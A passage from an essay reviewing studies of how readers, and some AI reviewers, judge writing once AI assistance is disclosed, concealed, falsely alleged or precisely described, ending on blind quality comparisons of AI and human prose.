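| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

People destroyed about 10% of the bonus even when the other person had no access to AI, so the punishment for using AI throughout was perhaps closer to a quarter of the bonus. It also cost only about 7 pence to destroy 36. Still, this shows that people can act on their disapproval of AI users, not just report it on a questionnaire.

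It is less clear how far the result applies to writing. An emoji-counter who looks up every answer does almost nothing to earn the bonus, while the divorce essayist did most of the work herself. But readers expect a personal essay to be sincere, which they don't expect of an emoji count, so they may have complaints unrelated to effort.

### Readers who want disclosure

*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026), a study from Macquarie University in Australia, compared what people say about disclosure with how they react to it. Its 547 participants read a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, either as a work email or as a social media post. Afterwards, they learned that JT had written it without AI, that he had used AI to refine and present his thoughts, or that AI had written all of it without his oversight. They then rated JT's trustworthiness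 from 1 to 7.

| Who wrote the message | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

Participants clearly trusted JT less when AI had written everything. With AI help, trust fell on social media but not detectably in the work email. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whatever the wording, and the email result doesn't rule out a small drop. With about 90 people in each group, a drop of up to about 0.4 points, or 8%, could have gone undetected. A small penalty for AI-assisted work emails is therefore compatible with both studies, but one of 16 to 20% is not.

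Sahebi and colleagues then asked about disclosure in general. Participants rated its importance at 5.40 out of 7 on average. They also predicted that disclosing AI help would hardly change their view of a text (an average of 4.17, where 4 meant no change and higher numbers meant a more positive view). The researchers see a paradox, because people ask writers to disclose AI use, expect to react fairly, and then penalise those who comply.

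The mismatch is smaller than it first appears, because the question was about using AI to "help" write a text. We should therefore compare the answers with reactions to AI-assisted messages, not with reactions to messages that JT had never checked. On that comparison, participants predicted their reaction to the email about right but their reaction to the social media post wrongly. People can also consistently want a piece of information and then think less of someone because of it. They are inconsistent only if they predict that it will make no difference.

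### What readers assume when a writer says nothing

Silence about AI help protects a writer's reputation if readers assume she wrote the text herself. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) tested this assumption in November 2024 with 647 American adults. Each participant imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you message, a nanny's application, an analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had generated all the emails, and the researchers had edited them only minimally.

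Some participants read that Alex had written every word of the email, and others that Alex had generated it all with AI and changed nothing. A third group read that either was possible. The rest got no information about how Alex had written it, as in ordinary life. All participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence, and the researchers combined these ratings into a standardised score.

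Alex scored 0.39 as a known human writer and −0.94 as a known AI user. This gap of 1.69 standard deviations is about seven times the average penalty in the fiction experiments. It may be so large partly because the AI user wrote none of the text, and partly because a friend's thanks mean little if the friend didn't write them. With no information about AI use, Alex scored 0.43, which is not significantly different from the first score.

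The participants who knew that the email might be AI-generated gave Alex a score of 0.13. Zhu and Molnar use this number to estimate how suspicious they were. They assume that an uncertain reader's impression, *I*ᵤ, is a weighted average of the impressions she would have if she knew the truth:

*I*ᵤ = (1 − *p*) × *I*ₕ + *p* × *I*ₐ

Here *I*ₕ is her impression of a known human writer, *I*ₐ is her impression of a known AI user, and *p* is the probability she assigns to the writer having used AI. Solving for *p* gives about 19%. The same calculation gives roughly zero for participants who received no information. Yet 46% of all participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

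Seven months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 654 other Americans and different messages, including a dating profile and a text apologising for a cancelled dinner. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports the same result. Even people who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely to suspect that others did. In the Macquarie experiment, about 18% of those who had just read that JT used AI help could not correctly say who had written the message, and nearly all of them named a human.

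Molnar told Dolan that heavy users of AI can seem more articulate without any loss of reputation "unless they admit that they used AI". This is bad for people who write their own messages, because they compete with polished texts that readers credit entirely to the sender.

### Silence among suspicious readers

The second experiment is about a year and a half old, and both experiments used personal or professional messages. In other settings, readers have already begun to suspect AI use without a label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines this suspicion in Amazon book reviews. It cites earlier work on the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe it is mixed in with human writing. In a marketplace that sells both, any book might be AI-generated, and readers have no reliable way to check.

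Readers of research may already respond better to disclosure of AI help than to silence. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants read research abstracts and judged their quality and trustworthiness. Those who learned that a language model had helped with an abstract expressed more trust in it. Those who were told nothing often became suspicious, even of abstracts written entirely by people. This is almost the reverse of what Zhu and Molnar found, probably because academic readers already think about AI and no longer take a missing disclosure as a sign of a human author. They may also care less about whether an abstract expresses its author's feelings.

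Molnar says that vigilance about AI has become routine at universities. He and Zhu are now testing whether people become more suspicious when the stakes are high, as in hiring or grading, or after bad experiences with AI. Using AI more often does not seem to be enough to make people more suspicious.

We can use Zhu and Molnar's formula to estimate how suspicious readers must be before silence harms a writer more than disclosure. Suppose a writer used AI only to refine her text, and readers who don't know this assume that either she or AI wrote everything. With the Macquarie ratings for a social media post, silence harms her standing less than disclosure until readers think there is about a 55% chance that AI wrote the whole post. For a work email, the threshold is only about 11%, because disclosing AI help to colleagues did so little harm.

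These thresholds are rough, especially the one for emails, which depends on a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They also leave out the risk of exposure. But they show why growing suspicion matters most to people who use AI lightly. Disclosing light use might reassure readers who would otherwise suspect heavier use. A writer whose text came entirely from AI doesn't get this benefit, because even very suspicious readers can't overestimate how much AI she used.

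On current evidence, staying silent about AI help is probably still safe for a thank-you note or a dating profile, though nobody seems to have repeated Zhu and Molnar's test in late 2026. It is much less clearly safe for a self-published book or a research abstract.

### Declaring that no AI was used

Writers may gain nothing by saying they used no AI. Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent tested this in a study of creative workers, including composers, published in *Academy of Management Discoveries*. Carnevale's article *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* reports that disclosing AI use harmed an employee's reputation, but saying they had not used it did not improve it. People judged employees who said nothing at least as favourably as those who said they had used no AI.

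FIU's *AI may boost productivity — but it can hurt a creator's reputation* (2026) also reports that creators who disclosed AI use faced negative judgements whatever their existing reputation. The researchers had asked whether fame would protect a creator who discloses, since people might see an established artist's use of AI as forward-thinking but dismiss a novice as dependent on it. In one experiment, participants evaluated a video game soundtrack.

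Zhu and Molnar's results suggest why saying that no AI was used helps so little. Their participants already gave Alex full credit for an email of unknown origin, so learning that Alex had written it could not raise their ratings. The statement would help more with readers who had AI in mind. Participants who knew that either Alex or AI could have written the email rated Alex 0.26 points lower than participants who knew Alex had written it, and the statement would have recovered this loss if they believed it.

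But readers might not believe a writer who says she didn't use AI. Zhu and Molnar told their participants that Alex was the author and had no reason to mislead them, whereas a writer has an obvious interest in claiming the work as her own. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, people destroyed 9.7% of the bonus when they knew that someone had not used the AI, but 11.5% when they had only that person's word for it. The difference is small, and people who claimed not to have used AI did not fare significantly worse than people who had no access to it. Niszczota and Grützner also note that nobody in their experiment could stay silent, and that participants saw the claims of non-use alongside admissions, which may have made them more suspicious than usual.

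Saying that no AI was used therefore has little value when readers aren't suspicious, and suspicious readers need more than the writer's word. This is especially a problem for honest writers, because anyone willing to conceal AI use can say the same thing.

### Why exposure costs more than disclosure

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party revealed someone's AI use than when the person disclosed it. The third party might be a colleague or someone who had run the work through a detector. Schilke told Ober that being exposed in this way is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

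The writer used AI in both cases, so AI use alone can't explain the additional loss of trust. A plausible explanation is that readers think the exposed writer worked improperly, just as they would have if she had disclosed her AI use, but also that she hid it from them, which makes them wonder what else she has hidden. A writer who discloses may also earn some trust for her honesty, which offsets a little of the loss. Schilke describes disclosure as a trade-off in which the penalty for what someone reveals outweighs the benefit of being open.

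The emoji experiment hints at how much admitting AI use helps. Participants destroyed 35.8% of a person's bonus when they were shown that the person had looked up every answer, and 32.3% when the person admitted it. The people whose use was shown hadn't concealed anything, because they knew from the start that others would see it. If admitting AI use reduces the penalty by only this much, most of the extra harm from exposure probably comes from the appearance of concealment.

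In that case, exposure should do less harm where nobody expected a disclosure. Stanley Druckenmiller's opinion piece, which his editor defended, fits this pattern. But Druckenmiller is a billionaire investor who doesn't need readers to admire his prose. The same revelation could do more damage to a novelist, even one whose publisher has no rule about AI.

Schilke and Reimann suggest in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy". Whether it is depends on the risk of exposure, which is much lower for a private email, whose readers probably won't wonder about AI, than for a newspaper essay.

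### False accusations

Outside experiments, exposure usually begins as an accusation that may be wrong. Readers can't distinguish a writer who had no AI use to disclose from one who is concealing it. Molnar told Dolan that some university instructors now see AI in writing that may be entirely human, and he pointed to a growing number of lawsuits against colleges by students who failed courses or were expelled over suspected AI use.

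Professional writers face the same risk. Neither her silence nor her 11 drafts protected the novelist whose agent dropped her over suspected AI use, if she was telling the truth. Readers who saw the detector's result for Jonathan Alpert's essay have to choose between a precise-looking percentage and his denial.

An accusation of AI use can do harm even if it doesn't convince readers. Suppose readers of an email like Alex's assumed a person wrote it, but after an accusation they think it equally likely that AI generated the whole message. By Zhu and Molnar's formula, the sender's score would fall by about 0.67 points, half the difference between the scores of a known human writer and a known AI user. The actual loss could be larger, because the formula doesn't account for suspicion that the sender was hiding something.

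Some writers face more risk than others. *LLM or Human?* warns that readers come to treat certain words and stylistic habits as signs of AI, although these may reflect a writer's first language or the conventions of her field. Someone who writes formal English as a second language may therefore attract more suspicion than a native speaker who used a chatbot and made the text more casual.

Sahebi and colleagues point out that someone who wants to discredit an argument can call it AI-generated without evidence, or even without believing it, knowing that readers will then take the argument less seriously. The author could respond by declaring that she used no AI, but the readers she most needs to convince are the least likely to believe her.

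## What makes the penalty larger or smaller

Estimates of the disclosure penalty range from a quarter of a standard deviation for short stories to well over one standard deviation for personal emails written entirely by AI. Those experiments differed in how much the AI did, the kind of text and who read it. Several researchers have varied such conditions within a single experiment, and their results are more useful to a writer than an overall average.

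### How much the AI did

In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Zhuoyan Li and colleagues compared two kinds of AI help. They paid 407 Americans to write a short argumentative essay or a short story. Some wrote alone. Others wrote their own draft and could send parts of it to ChatGPT, which was set up to polish text but not to add content. For the rest, ChatGPT wrote the first draft and the person directed the revisions. Then 786 other people each rated six of these texts from one to five stars. The researchers told only about half of the raters how the writers had worked.

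Disclosure lowered the ratings of both essays and stories that ChatGPT had drafted. When ChatGPT had only polished the text, disclosure lowered the ratings of stories but had no detectable effect on essays. Among raters who were confident in their own writing, ratings fell by 0.32 stars for essays that ChatGPT had drafted, 0.26 for stories it had drafted and 0.18 for stories it had polished.

Li and colleagues suggest that raters give less credit to a writer who did less work, and that they may also expect more from a text once they know a chatbot could have improved it. People who let ChatGPT draft their text did spend much less time writing.

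The texts that ChatGPT drafted for these writers got significantly higher ratings than those people wrote alone, so they may still have been rated higher after disclosure. Most label experiments can't show this. But the writers chose how to work, and those who chose ChatGPT may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The share of ChatGPT-drafted essays among the best-rated tenth fell significantly once raters knew about ChatGPT's role, but the ranking of the stories hardly changed.

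Readers also react to what they imagine the AI did. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in two experiments. In the first, labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, averaged across perceived accuracy and willingness to share. Labeling it "False" lowered them by 0.56 points. The AI label had a similar effect whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or AI had written it.

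In the second experiment, some participants first read an explanation of the label. One group read that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style, a second that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings by 0.08 points in the third group and by 0.10 points among people who had read no explanation. It had no detectable effect in the first two groups. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people assume full automation unless they learn otherwise.

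The penalty was small to begin with, so the explanations couldn't have reduced it much. The researchers also made sure that people took in the explanations by asking a question about them and then showing them again, which a newspaper can't do with its readers.

Telling readers that AI wrote the first draft lowered ratings of essays and stories in one study, but not ratings of headlines in the other. The raters of essays and stories were judging a piece of work and deciding whether its writer deserved a bonus, so it made sense for them to consider how much of the work was the writer's. A headline's accuracy does not depend on who drafted the article. The explanations also differed. The headline readers learned that a journalist had supplied the sources, while the essay raters learned that the writer had prompted ChatGPT even for the revisions.

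The fiction experiments are harder to reconcile with these results. Raj and colleagues found that readers marked a story down as much when told that a person had written it "using an AI model" as when told that AI had written all of it. Perhaps readers took the phrase to mean that AI had done nearly everything, as the headline readers did. If so, a more exact disclosure would have reduced the penalty.

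Readers of fiction may also object to any AI help with the words, because they want the words to come from a person. The polished stories support this, since they lost stars even though ChatGPT had added no content, while the polished essays didn't detectably lose any. But the estimated loss was somewhat smaller for polished stories than for stories ChatGPT had drafted, which suggests that the amount of help matters in fiction too. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure, and the polished stories weren't the same stories as the drafted ones. A better test would attach several exact descriptions of AI help to one story and give each version to a different group of readers.

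### Messages, manuals and fiction

Most experiments use one or two kinds of text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Hiroki Nakano and colleagues used 18 texts with six purposes: to persuade, to interact with someone, to reflect on experience, to describe, to explore a question and to imagine. The texts included a letter to a friend in hospital, a diary entry, a tutorial on new equipment and a passage from a novel.

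Each of 261 Japanese participants rated the imaginary writers of four texts. The researchers then told them that AI had "generated or edited" a percentage of the text, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the writer again. The analysis used 990 pairs of before-and-after ratings. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, and the researchers had only translated and corrected them.

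The larger the AI's share of the writing, the more readers' ratings of the author fell on all five measures: trustworthiness, caring, competence, likability and the wish to meet the author again. The purpose of the text also mattered. On a seven-point scale, trust fell about a third of a point more for personal letters and emails than for descriptive texts such as the tutorial, and caring and likability ratings fell about half a point more.

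Competence ratings showed the opposite pattern, falling by about 0.3 points less for letters and emails than for descriptive texts such as tutorials and encyclopedia entries, where readers mainly want the author to know the subject. Ratings for interpersonal and persuasive writing fell less, but they still fell on average, so Nakano and colleagues' figures don't support their statement that AI use "boosted perceived competence" in those kinds of writing.

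Readers' comments show the same division. The researchers sorted 929 comments into nine themes. Descriptive and interpersonal texts happened to receive 155 comments each.

| Complaint | Comments on descriptive texts | Comments on letters and emails |
|---|---|---|
| The author seems less credible or expert | 39 | 7 |
| The style is mechanical or unnatural | 22 | 21 |
| The author made too little effort | 11 | 10 |
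| The text has lost its sincerity or warmth | 7 | 22 |
| AI is out of place in this kind of text | 4 | 29 |

Tutorial readers mostly worried about whether the author knew the subject and had checked the facts, while letter readers mostly worried about whether the author meant it. Complaints about effort were equally common for tutorials and letters, and three quarters of these complaints came from people who had learned that AI wrote at least half of the text.

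This is compatible with Rae's finding that the kind of text made no difference, because none of her texts was addressed to a particular person. The penalty may depend on whether a text is meant to inform or entertain or is addressed to the reader personally.

The six purposes are too broad to give a writer precise guidance. Persuasive texts, which included a campaign speech and an apology, lost about as much trust overall as descriptive ones. Yet participants objected to the apology in particular, and one did so even when the AI's share was only 10%. The percentages are also crude, as the researchers acknowledge, because one highlighted sentence might contain the author's whole argument and another a minor detail.

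### Readers' knowledge and confidence

A writer usually cares about particular readers, such as an editor, a client or a friend, who may react quite differently from the average. Li and colleagues found that people disagreed more about the same text after disclosure, and the increase was significant for essays ChatGPT had drafted and stories it had polished. Disclosure therefore makes a rating less predictable as well as lower, which matters a lot when a single editor decides.

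People who were confident in their own writing lowered their ratings in three of the four cases, while less confident people did so in only one. For essays that ChatGPT had drafted, ratings fell by 0.32 stars among the confident and 0.23 among the less confident, a gap that could easily be due to chance with this number of raters. Still, Altay and Gilardi describe an older experiment that points the same way. Dutch journalists preferred news articles with a human label, while other Dutch readers tended to prefer the same articles with a computer label. People who write for a living may be harder to please because they know how much work the AI saved, or because they compete with it. This matters to writers because the people who choose texts for publication often write themselves.

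Knowledge of AI seems to make readers more tolerant, but not in every case. In the Japanese experiment, people who rated their own AI skills highly lowered their opinion of the author less as the AI's share rose. Self-rated skill mattered less than the purpose of the text, so a reader who knows AI well may still dislike getting a letter of encouragement written by a chatbot. It is also unclear which skill matters. For trust, the effect is linked to the ability to recognise AI in the main results, but to the ability to use it in the appendix.

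Li and colleagues found that ratings for texts drafted by ChatGPT fell mainly among people who knew little about ChatGPT, by 0.39 stars for essays and 0.28 for stories. But ratings for stories polished by ChatGPT fell mainly among people who knew it well. The researchers don't explain this. Perhaps experienced users suspected that ChatGPT had done more than edit, but with so many subgroups the result may also be due to chance.

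### Experts who no longer had to guess

Machine-learning experts are the clearest exception to the penalty. In *LLM or Human?*, Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people to judge abstracts of research papers. Most had or were working towards a doctorate, and all had used large language models. The abstracts came in three versions: the human original, an AI model's rewrite of it, and one the model generated from the full paper. About half of the participants knew which version they were reading, and the rest had to guess.

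Participants rated their agreement with positive statements, such as "The abstract is trustworthy", from −2 to 2. The averages for trust were as follows.

| Version of the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people and edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Generated by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew that AI had edited an abstract trusted it much more than readers who did not know. Readers then saw all three versions of an abstract and chose their favourite. Among those who knew which version was which, 55% chose the AI-edited one, while those who had to guess showed no clear preference.

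Akpinar and colleagues attribute this to participants guessing who wrote the abstract when they weren't told. Those participants suspected every version, including the human one. They looked for awkward phrases, jargon and suspicious words, but were no better than chance at identifying the version. One reader praised an AI-generated abstract as the work of a well-educated researcher, while another blamed a language model for the complicated phrases in a human one. Participants who knew the author didn't have to guess, so they looked at whether the abstract reported numbers and explained what was new.

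In the usual label experiment, the comparison group has no reason to think about AI. In this study, the researchers asked that group whether AI was involved, which probably created some of the suspicion that disclosure then removed. The result shows that disclosure works better than leaving readers with an open question about AI, but not that it works better than saying nothing to readers who aren't wondering. Conference reviewers and editors, however, are often wondering already.

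The experts' trust also depended on how much the AI had done. Readers who had to guess trusted the AI-generated abstract slightly more than the human one, by 0.13 points, while readers who knew trusted it less, by 0.24. Relative to the human abstract, then, trust in the fully generated abstract was lower when readers knew about the AI, but trust in the AI-edited one was not. This agrees with the essays, where AI drafting led to a detectable penalty and AI polishing did not.

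These differences are rough estimates, because the sample was small and the reported tests compare each average only with a neutral zero, not with the other group's average. The experts also liked AI more than most people do, so their reactions are a poor guide to how readers would respond to a novelist who disclosed using it. About 39% welcomed AI in research but wanted authors to disclose it, and another 35% were so positive that they saw little need for disclosure. Sixteen of the 69 worked at the technology company where the researchers did the study.

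### The writer's race and gender

Disclosure would also be unfair if it penalized some groups of writers more than others. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, tested this with one human-written health article. All 1,970 participants read the same text, but the author's photograph, name and biography varied to suggest different races (Asian, Black or White) and genders (man, woman or non-binary). For half of the participants, the page also included a statement that the article "was created with assistance from Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools".

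The researchers tried to hide the experiment's purpose, since people who realise their prejudice is being measured may correct for it. Each participant saw only one author, and only 1.1% guessed the purpose.

Cheong and colleagues found that disclosure lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference by the author's race or gender. The experiment needed nearly 2,000 people to detect a penalty that small, so it couldn't reliably detect a difference of the same size between groups of a few hundred. Only 53% of participants correctly recalled the author's race, the author's gender and whether there had been a disclosure, so some of them are unlikely to have combined all three when judging the article. Large differences between groups of writers seem unlikely for this article, but small ones remain possible.

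The researchers then gave the same pages to two AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which produced 2,520 ratings. Disclosure lowered the models' ratings by 0.11 and 0.13 points. Unlike the human raters, the models also rated some groups of authors higher than others. Without a disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.14 points above Asian authors, and Qwen rated women 0.13 points above men. With a disclosure, these gaps largely disappeared, because ratings fell more for the groups each model had rated higher.

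These results don't support predictions about how an AI system will treat Black writers or women in general. The two models favoured different groups, both models are now old, and all 2,520 ratings are of one article. Repeated ratings make the estimate for that article more precise, but they don't show how the models would rate other articles.

### AI models as readers

AI models increasingly screen job applications, grade essays and help review research papers, so a machine may read a writer's disclosure before a person does. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reports that AI judges share people's preference for human authors in literary writing. The most detailed evidence concerns research papers.

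In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where authors must state how they used AI, and replaced only that statement. The new statements ranged from no AI use to a paper "written entirely by generative AI tools", and most of them were closely based on statements in real submissions. Six AI models from Google, Anthropic and TypeSafe AI then rated the papers on the conference's scale from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews in October and November 2026.

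The table compares the ratings given with each statement to those given with a statement that the authors had used no AI. Each range runs from the most negative to the most positive average difference across the models and the ways of asking for a rating.

| What the statement said AI did | Difference in rating | Models with a significant penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 | None |
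| Wrote code and edited the text | −0.03 to +0.09 | None |
| Helped with methods, analysis and editing | −0.05 to +0.05 | None |
| Planned and ran the experiments and drafted the text, with authors reviewing each step | −0.48 to +0.03 | Three of six |
| Did everything | −4.12 to −0.22 | All six |

Finding no penalty for assistance is more informative here than in smaller studies, because the results rule out an average loss of more than about 0.2 points for any of the three lighter kinds of help. The small penalty that Cheong and colleagues measured in older models would also be about 0.2 points on this scale, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other. They also worded their disclosures differently. "Created with assistance from AI tools" could mean almost any kind of help, while the statement about polishing said that the authors had used AI only for grammar and style and listed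 what they hadn't used it for.

The way someone asks for a rating can affect it more than the disclosure does. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 4.12 points off papers said to be written entirely by AI when it gave only a rating, but 0.51 points when it wrote a review first. The penalty didn't shrink this much for every model. Perhaps writing about a paper's strengths and weaknesses ties the rating more closely to the paper's content.

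Small penalties can still change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference at which a single AI reviewer accepted the best 27.4% of papers. They then changed the statement on one accepted paper at a time to say that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. For the three models with a significant penalty, this raised the rejection rate by 8 to 18 percentage points compared with reviewing the unchanged paper again. Real conferences use several reviewers and a person who weighs their opinions, so the actual effect would probably be smaller.

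Leysen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested whether human reviewers would respond to these statements in the same way. They cite an analysis of real peer review in which people rated weak papers lower when a detector attributed some of the text to AI, but did not do this with strong papers. If disclosure works similarly, it would lower the ratings of good papers less.

### Choosing the words

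A writer who used AI lightly has good reason to say exactly what it did, at least in news, argument and research. Without an explanation, readers of headlines assumed that AI had done everything, and the penalty became undetectable when they learned that it had only polished the text. "I used ChatGPT to check my grammar" should therefore draw a smaller penalty than "AI was used in writing this article". Some phrases that seem specific are still ambiguous. Leysen and colleagues found real disclosures with the phrase "assist with writing this paper", which could refer to punctuation or to the research itself.

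Giving AI's share of the work as a percentage is specific but probably not very helpful, because 20% could be routine background or the central idea. A short disclosure could instead cover points that mattered in the vignettes by Fang and colleagues, such as how much the writer directed the AI and how much of its output she kept. Writers' own sense of what is worth mentioning is an unreliable guide, because when a writer had given the AI little direction, people imagining themselves as readers saw more need for disclosure and people imagining themselves as writers saw less.

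Studies conflict on how much detail a disclosure should give. In the small experiment by Prajod and colleagues, a detailed disclosure under news articles reduced trust, but a one-line disclosure did not. Altay and Gilardi, however, cite an American experiment in which the loss of trust in AI-generated news was much smaller when readers also saw a list of the AI's sources. A list of sources lets readers check the article, while a list of the AI's tasks may only give them more to object to. If that explains the results, journalists should prioritize listing sources over describing what the AI did, but no one has compared the two directly.

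It is also unclear whether it helps to say that a person checked the text and takes responsibility for it. The statement that all six AI reviewers penalised was the only statement of AI use that didn't say this. It was also the only one in which AI did everything, so we can't tell how much the omission mattered. Nakano and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people writing in a second language might win readers' sympathy by explaining that AI helped them with the language.

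The evidence is thinnest for personal writing. In the Japanese experiment, even a small amount of AI help with an apology drew complaints, and a better-worded disclosure may not help when readers object that the writer should have found the words herself. The divorce essayist could write that the story and first draft are hers, and that a chatbot suggested changes to the order and style, about half of which she accepted. That statement is precise and describes fairly light help. But a personal essay is the kind of text that readers most want to come from a person, and none of these researchers tested a statement like hers on one.

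## Whether readers are mistaken to rate disclosed text lower

Both groups in a label experiment read identical words. If the quality of a text depends only on its words, readers who rate it lower after a disclosure must be responding to something other than its quality. The University of Michigan describes this reaction as an "anti-AI bias". Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) goes further and calls it "an aesthetic prejudice" to think a story is worth more because of the life and hard work behind it.

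When two groups rate the quality of the same text differently, at least one of them is wrong, but the experiment can't show which. Readers may overrate whatever they think a person wrote. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) explains the gap this way for persuasive writing. Neither group has to be wrong, though, if readers were rating more than the words. Someone who says how much a story appeals to her, or how far she trusts a report, may have good reason to consider things other than the text.

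### How AI prose fares in blind ratings

If AI usually wrote worse than people, a disclosure would be a fair warning. Blind ratings, in which readers don't know who or what wrote a text, can test whether it does.

For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) paid 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. For each passage, the writer received 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen. Three AI models from 2024 got the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, for 30 living authors, training it further on each author's complete works.

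The 28 writers and 131 other college-educated readers then compared human and AI passages with the same content. No writer judged their own work. Three writers and five other readers judged each pair, and the table shows how often the majority of each group thought the AI passage was better written.

| AI passage | Trained writers chose AI | Other readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| From a model with instructions only | 17.3% | 56.0% |
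| From the fine-tuned model | 62.2% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that it removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that had made the AI's writing recognizable. The other readers also preferred the fine-tuned model, but their 56% preference for the ordinary models could easily be due to chance.

Ordinary readers praised passages that flowed and were easy to follow, while the trained writers paid more attention to narrative voice and imagery. One ordinary reader complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. The trained writers also agreed with each other far more. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was between 0.41 and 0.67, against 0.07 to 0.22 for the ordinary readers.

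A model trained on everything a famous author published is well suited to imitating that author for a few hundred words. The human writers were working in someone else's voice, and such short passages can't test plot or structure. A writer who asks a chatbot for a draft gets something closer to the ordinary models' work, which the trained judges disliked, although today's models may do better than those of 2024.

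AI also scored higher in a study of complete stories, *Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told every reader that either a person or ChatGPT had written the story, regardless of who actually had. The test therefore wasn't blind, but the researchers could still separate the effect of the story from the effect of the label. Il Foglio reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and that believing in a human author added a further 3%. AI stories labelled as human received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

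The label therefore affected ratings less than the story itself did. If the two effects add up, an honestly labelled AI story would still score about 3% higher for quality than an honestly labelled human one. But there were only three stories of each kind, and three different human stories might have been rated higher than the AI stories.

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence got a similar result from an informal test on his blog, in which readers scored very short stories by ChatGPT and by established fantasy authors. Lawrence (2025) reports that the AI stories scored higher on average and included the overall favourite. One of these fantasy authors took the test and picked two AI stories as the best.

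Whole books may be different. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than the rest. Sales also depend on covers, advertising and an author's existing readers, so lower sales don't show that the books were worse.

For ordinary readers, learning that AI wrote a short story is poor evidence that it is badly written. If anything, they should expect to like it slightly more. Trained readers had better reason to expect weak prose, at least from a 2024 chatbot without fine-tuning.

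### Origin as evidence

If you read a restaurant review and then learned that the reviewer had never eaten there, you would be right to rely on it less, even though the words were the same. You would have assumed that whoever praised the fish had tasted it. An article in Scientific American makes a similar point about chatbots, whose apparent knowledge comes from patterns in text and not from contact with the world.

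Readers usually can't tell from a text how it was produced. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell human writing from the output of six AI models. A disclosure may therefore be a reader's only clue to how an article was produced.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 4 in 100 human-written articles contain an invented quotation, and 12 in 100 AI-generated ones do. A reader who can't check the quotations should trust an article less once she learns that AI generated it, even though most such articles contain no invented quotations. Her lower rating isn't a mistake even if the article turns out to be accurate, because she was judging a risk. But her reaction is sound only if AI makes such errors more common in the publication she is reading.

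Reading more carefully won't always reveal errors. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, journalism students in China and Vietnam rated AI-generated news higher than human news for its headlines and coverage, and about the same for factual accuracy. But those accuracy ratings were impressions, and an invented quotation can look exactly like a real one, as the audience of the rector's AI-written inaugural address discovered.

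Better evidence should override this kind of suspicion. If an editor has checked every quotation against a recording, it hardly matters whether a person or a model typed the article. Readers of the AI-labelled headlines seem to have adjusted this way once they learned what a journalist had contributed. Readers who still doubt the quotations after credible checks are no longer using the article's origin as evidence of whether the quotations are accurate.

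Knowing whether AI helped write a text can also be a clue to its literary quality, but mostly before anyone has read it. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compared three ways of writing stories with AI. Under one, called "Human Confirmation", the average rating for interest fell from 4.96 without AI to 4.72 with it. The rating did not fall significantly under the other two, and the researchers conclude that people need to take an active part in developing the ideas and the outline. An editor with 300 submissions might reasonably use such information to decide what to read first, but after reading a story she can judge for herself how interesting it is.

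### Writing as an achievement

Readers may also admire a story as its writer's achievement, and philosophers have long argued over whether such admiration should affect a judgement of the work. Their usual example is forgery. In 1937 a leading expert on Dutch art praised a newly discovered *Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer. In 1945 Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it, and its reputation collapsed even though it looked the same.

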